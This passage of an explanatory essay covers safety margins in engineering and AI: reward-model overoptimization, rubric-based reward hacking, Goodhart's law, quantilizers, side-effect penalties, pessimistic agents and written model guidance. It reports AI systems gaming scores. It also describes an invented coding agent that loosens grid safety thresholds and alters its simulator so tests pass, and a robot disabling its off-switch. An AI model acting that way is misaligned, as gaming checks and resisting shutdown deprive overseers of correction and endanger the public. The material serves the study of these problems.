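The remaining protection must also still be there when someone needs it. A nuclear operator who cites cautious accident assumptions to excuse a faulty meter should not cite them again to justify higher power. Someone therefore has to record what each reserve covers and who has already drawn on it. Deciding in advance what would end the reduction also helps. US pipeline operators, for instance, can no longer keep a higher pressure near new houses if the pipe body leaks or ruptures in service.

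Reducing a margin is much safer when failure is reversible, but the aircraft and spacecraft cases show that reversibility is not essential. Nobody can undo a mid-air collision, but aircraft reach the wrong height far more often than they collide, so authorities can measure the danger without waiting for an accident. Spacecraft engineers have far fewer flights to learn from, and they made a much smaller cut. They lowered the safety factor by a fifteenth, while the aviation authorities halved the vertical separation between aircraft.

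All five examples are reductions that people kept, so they don't show that meeting the conditions guarantees success. The conditions do help explain some of the failures. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had early warning from eroded O-rings, and the joint had a second ring as a backup. But NASA did not stop flying to correct the joint, and the cold stiffened both rings.

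## How can a margin be built into an AI system?

A chip with Razor circuitry can check each signal against a second, later reading. Developers who train an AI system to do what people want usually have an easily computed score that approximates what people want, but no equally easy way to check that score. Training the system to score higher makes it more useful up to a point, after which a higher score can mean worse results. A margin for an AI system is therefore a deliberate limit on how far it optimizes its score, or on what it may do to raise it.

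### When a higher score means a worse answer

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a program that scores responses. They show people many thousands of pairs of responses, ask which response in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model to predict the answers. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. In a simpler method called best-of-n, the chatbot writes n responses and the developers keep the highest-scoring one.

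Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push such a score. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues optimized against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score, which they treated as true quality, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the true gain followed this formula:

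R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the chatbot's usual ones. Its square is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The gain peaks when d reaches α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance nothing is left of it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

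| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. When they trained the chatbot instead of picking among its responses, the true score again rose and then fell, though over a greater distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for trained chatbots also fits methods that use no separate reward model.

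The optimizer's curse alone would not cause this fall. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality, half of any apparent gain would be real, and the true score would keep rising. Some errors in the highest-scoring responses' scores must therefore be larger or more systematic than this.

Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger one gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes of an old model are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the quality of the score matters more here than the ability of the system optimizing for it.

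The same pattern appears in newer training methods. For tasks without a single right answer, developers now often have an AI judge grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters this way and had a stronger judge from another developer regrade test answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent.

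Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. Ignoring about half of them shrank the drop on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, but the true score still peaked and then declined.

"True" quality in these studies is an estimate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, in which a criterion counts as met only if three leading models from different developers all agree that it is. Even these models agree with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another.

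### Can developers find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization because they cannot tell in advance at what point further optimization will start to work against their intended goal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

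The argument starts from the premise that a trained system never fits its objective exactly, because its capacity, training data and search time are all finite. The objective also falls short of the developers' intentions, because nobody can write down everything people want. The effect of strong optimization then depends on how common very large errors in the score are compared with very large real improvements. If the errors are rarer, further optimization keeps helping. If they are more common, the highest-scoring systems are mostly those with the largest errors, and the true value can fall, in some cases without limit.

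Developers cannot tell which case they are in, because measuring the errors would require the true goal, which nobody can write down. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should either stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin or restrict a model's capacity so that further optimization is impossible.

One weakness is that not knowing what the tails are like is not evidence that they are bad. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default because errors can grow in any direction the objective leaves open. That judgement is reasonable, but it does not follow from the mathematics. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a score is too high by the same amount for every response. The score still ranks the responses perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm.

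In narrow settings, developers can also estimate the breaking point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a reward model trained on M comparisons can support optimization. In their simplified theory, the true gain is roughly at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

The gain in true quality can grow with K, the KL divergence that the developers allow, until K reaches about log(p × M). Here p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given question, and M is the number of comparisons in the data. Beyond that point, the data contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts.

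This growth is slow. If every response is relevant, so that p is 1, collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the theoretical maximum by only about 40 per cent. The theory also gives only a wide range for the limit. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gain and showed that developers can achieve a somewhat smaller gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound corresponds to choosing the best of about 800,000 responses, and the achievable gain to choosing the best of about 1,500. A developer would still need to test where in that range the true score peaks.

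Such tests work only if something can judge quality better than the score does. Gao, Yang and Aouad all used a stronger model for this, but there may be no stronger judge for the most capable system. The argument of Maier and colleagues is most convincing for such a system, but it also makes their own remedy harder to justify, because nobody can show that a limit is safely below the breaking point without knowing where that point is.

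Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will do catastrophically badly unless its designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization does better than none. They call this Goldilocks' law, but the proof does not establish how much optimization is right. The catastrophe result assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about outcomes outside a small group of similar ones, whereas people generalize much more widely about what they want.

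In their main example, which is invented, a coding agent manages software for a power grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The example shows how an optimizer could remove a physical safety margin while the score its owners watch improves.

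An unknown breaking point matters more when developers can't undo an overshoot. Yang's team could go back to the model saved at step 240, so they lost little more than computing time by passing the peak. The operators of the power grid could not undo a blackout. Developers can therefore search for the breaking point by crossing it in a closed test, but they need to set a limit in advance where crossing it would do lasting harm.

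### Choosing from the top of a trusted range

Developers can also limit each choice a system makes. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

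For the floor beam, the trusted distribution could be the designs that qualified engineers would produce. With q at 0.1, the program would choose at random among the cheapest 10 per cent of those designs. An ordinary optimizer would instead look for the cheapest beam that meets the rules, even if no engineer would draw it.

If D(a) is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) satisfies:

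Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

No action becomes more than 1 ÷ q times as likely as it was. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up the results gives the main guarantee, as long as harm is never negative:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution ÷ q

Suppose one in 1,000 of the engineers' designs would collapse, so the baseline harm is 0.001 collapses per beam. With q at 0.1, the bound is 0.01. With q at 0.01, it is 0.1, and with q at 0.001, it is 1, which gives no protection. The quantilizer reaches the bound only if all the bad designs are among those it chooses from. That could easily happen here, since a design that lacks necessary steel is also cheap. If collapses were unrelated to cost, the risk would stay at 0.001.

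The bound holds even if no one knows why a beam might collapse, and it does not weaken as the program gets better at ranking designs. This is an unusual advantage over margins that engineers calculate from a model. Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, since it makes no response more than n times as likely, but at an n of 60,000 that guarantee provides very little protection.

Developers more often limit the KL divergence, which restricts how far a program departs from a trusted system on average, but not how much more likely any single action becomes. If the trusted system takes a disastrous action one time in a million, a program with a KL limit of 1 could take it about 9.5 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence (a q of about 0.37) would take it at most 2.7 times in a million. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early,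 and did not give a better true score at any given KL divergence.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recorded human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards. In another, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey did not want. Ordinary optimizers exploited the scores in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than them by the true measure each time. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

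The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If engineers never design for a new kind of storm, their cheapest designs will not survive it. The bound also weakens quickly when a program makes many choices in a row. With q at 0.1, a single action becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten actions could become 10 billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A program could avoid this compounding by choosing an entire plan at once, but people would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

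A quantilizer also gives up unusual good ideas along with unusual bad ones. If people would think of an excellent plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q set to 0.01 would pick it at most once in 10,000. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Charging for side effects

A different kind of margin charges a program for changing things unrelated to its task. The difficulty is that nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method that needs no list, called attainable utility preservation. They give the program a set of extra goals, which can be random, and charge it for any change in how well it could pursue them:

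penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the program could still collect for extra goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the total reward it could collect for all the extra goals after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

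Suppose a factory robot has three extra goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut would break a machine and leave them worth 10, 4 and 3. These values fall by a total of 13, which is the penalty. Dividing it by the scale of 30 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 reduces the shortcut's score by about 0.29. The robot will take a harmless route unless the shortcut's reward is at least that much higher.

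The formula penalizes increases as well as decreases in the robot's prospects for each goal. A robot that expects someone to switch it off could improve its prospects for every goal by disabling the switch, and a formula that penalized only decreases would not penalize this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a robot had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Adding five random goals was enough to prevent this side effect, even though none of them was about crates. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one.

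The simplest version of the penalty failed a test with an off-switch because it measured effects only one step ahead. The robot would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Staying on permanently was worth 250, and doing nothing for one step was worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore counted a change of 1 instead of 250. Comparing longer sequences of actions corrects this, but the robot then needs a model that accurately predicts their results.

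The penalty can also stop useful work. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the robot could do nothing afterward. With λ above 1, the penalty for finishing exceeded the reward, and the robot never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. The adapted method adjusts λ after each observed success or failure to hold violations near a target rate, which suits frequent small harms better than a single disaster.

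The method assumes that actions that harm people also change what the program itself could achieve. That is likely in a tiny grid, where almost everything affects the program, but less likely elsewhere. For example, thinning a floor beam barely changes a design program's later options, so the penalty might add almost nothing for the risk to the people below.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

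A pessimistic agent considers several models of the world and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized version. The agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. If M is the set of models it keeps and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of plan π under model ν, the agent chooses the plan that maximizes:

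min V(π, ν), over all ν in M

The threshold β sets the size of the margin. Suppose an agent has three models of how floors fail, with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent. A thin beam is worth 10, 8 and −20 under these models, and a thick one is worth 7, 7 and 5. The thin beam has the higher expected value, at 8.0 against 6.9. If β is 0.9, the agent keeps only the first two models and still chooses the thin beam, but if β is 0.99, it keeps all three and chooses the thick one.

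A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before, even if nobody has listed such events in advance.

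The proof requires the agent's models to include the true one and some in which a new kind of event turns out very badly. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that nobody could run as described. The closest practical test is the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, in which a guardrail that accounted for very unlikely theories blocked nearly everything. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, using every score sufficiently correlated with the true one instead of a single score.

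The guarantee that comes from pessimism about new events applies to new kinds of cures as well as new kinds of disasters. An agent that avoids both fails to provide much of what people want from very capable systems.

All three designs measure caution by how far the system departs from a baseline that people already consider safe. For a quantilizer the baseline is what people usually do, for a side-effect penalty it is doing nothing, and for a pessimistic agent it is what the mentor has done. None of these baselines is safe in every situation, since a driverless car that does nothing at 30 metres per second, for example, will soon crash.

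### Margins written as instructions

AI companies mostly use written guidance to ask their models to be cautious. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It says Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, and it defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic chose this priority because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, so it serves as a safety margin against undetected errors.

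The constitution also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, told models acting on a user's behalf to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

These instructions resemble the formal designs. Asking a person before a destructive step is like deferring to a mentor, and preferring reversible steps has the same purpose as a side-effect penalty. But an instruction to take special care has no numerical parameter like q, λ or β, so nobody can calculate how much protection it gives. Developers can only learn its effect by testing how the model applies it.

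Good results in tests may not carry over to new situations. Maier and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs. It may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background, because it has learned to associate insects with leaves. This is a particular problem for safety margins, because people need them most in situations the system wasn't trained for. Even a direct instruction may fail, as it did in some of the Mythos 5 replays.

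### Would ordinary engineering practice be enough?

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI developers should borrow more from established engineering. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. A year later he asked for a specification hundreds of pages long, covering how a system should behave in each area of use and what errors are acceptable.

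The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do what the most capable people do. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Sun's outer atmosphere. He writes that the firm's engineers had to know exactly what a device should do and in what conditions, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They then compared those predictions with measurements from many tests. Even if the device passed, a mismatch could reveal a cause of failure missing from their model of the device.

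Byrnes doubts that anyone could meet the first requirement for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Much of the value of such an AI would come from doing things its developers had not thought of.

One approach is to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes argues that a capable system held to the letter of a list will find loopholes, however long the list is. Developers would not need a long list if they could make the system follow the spirit of a rule, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. However, engineers often specify hazards without specifying every action. A commenter on the essay points to industrial safety methods that identify the outcomes to prevent and the conditions in which they become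 possible. For instance, someone who wants to keep equipment from being struck by lightning can treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to avoid.

Another commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99 per cent success rate at resisting certain attacks. Byrnes points out that a car might be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Developers can test an AI system safely only where it can do little damage, and a system with real power would face different conditions. Testing gradually stronger systems may not solve this problem. Byrnes compares it to checking whether a nuclear weapon will ignite the atmosphere by setting off progressively larger ones.

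Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than it first seems. Byrnes calls the engineers' practices the bare minimum for making a new system work the first time, and hopes that developers will eventually apply them to an AI's motives rather than its individual actions. They disagree about whether developers can start now with detailed specifications or first need a much deeper understanding of the systems. The answer probably depends on the use. An AI that reads flow meters at a power plant has a defined task, known conditions and measurements to check its readings against. Byrnes's objection is strongest for systems that owners want to act independently in situations nobody has described.

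### What caution costs

A commenter on Byrnes's essay who has long worked on large cloud systems reports that, beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement is far more burdensome than the one before. The burdens include omitting features that engineers cannot prove correct, making changes more slowly and monitoring the system more closely. The commenter also expects any serious attempt to slow down for safety to fail because of competition. Byrnes thinks that AI companies generally lack the time, the culture and even the desire for such rigorous engineering.

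Some margins don't put a company at a disadvantage. In the medical experiment, stopping at step 240 would have saved 360 steps of training and produced a better model. A company that can detect the peak has its own reasons to stop there, but detecting it requires a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge for the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues could afford it for occasional checks but not for every response in training. Rubric dropout needed no extra judging and caused no measurable loss on the training tasks, so competition gives companies little reason to avoid it.

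Safety margins are harder to keep when they protect people other than the system's owner. A quantilizer that passes over the best plan, or an agent that stops to ask before a risky step, is slower or less capable. If the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders, the owner gets little in return for the lost performance. A rival can offer the same system with a smaller margin, and customers may not be able to tell the difference until something goes wrong.
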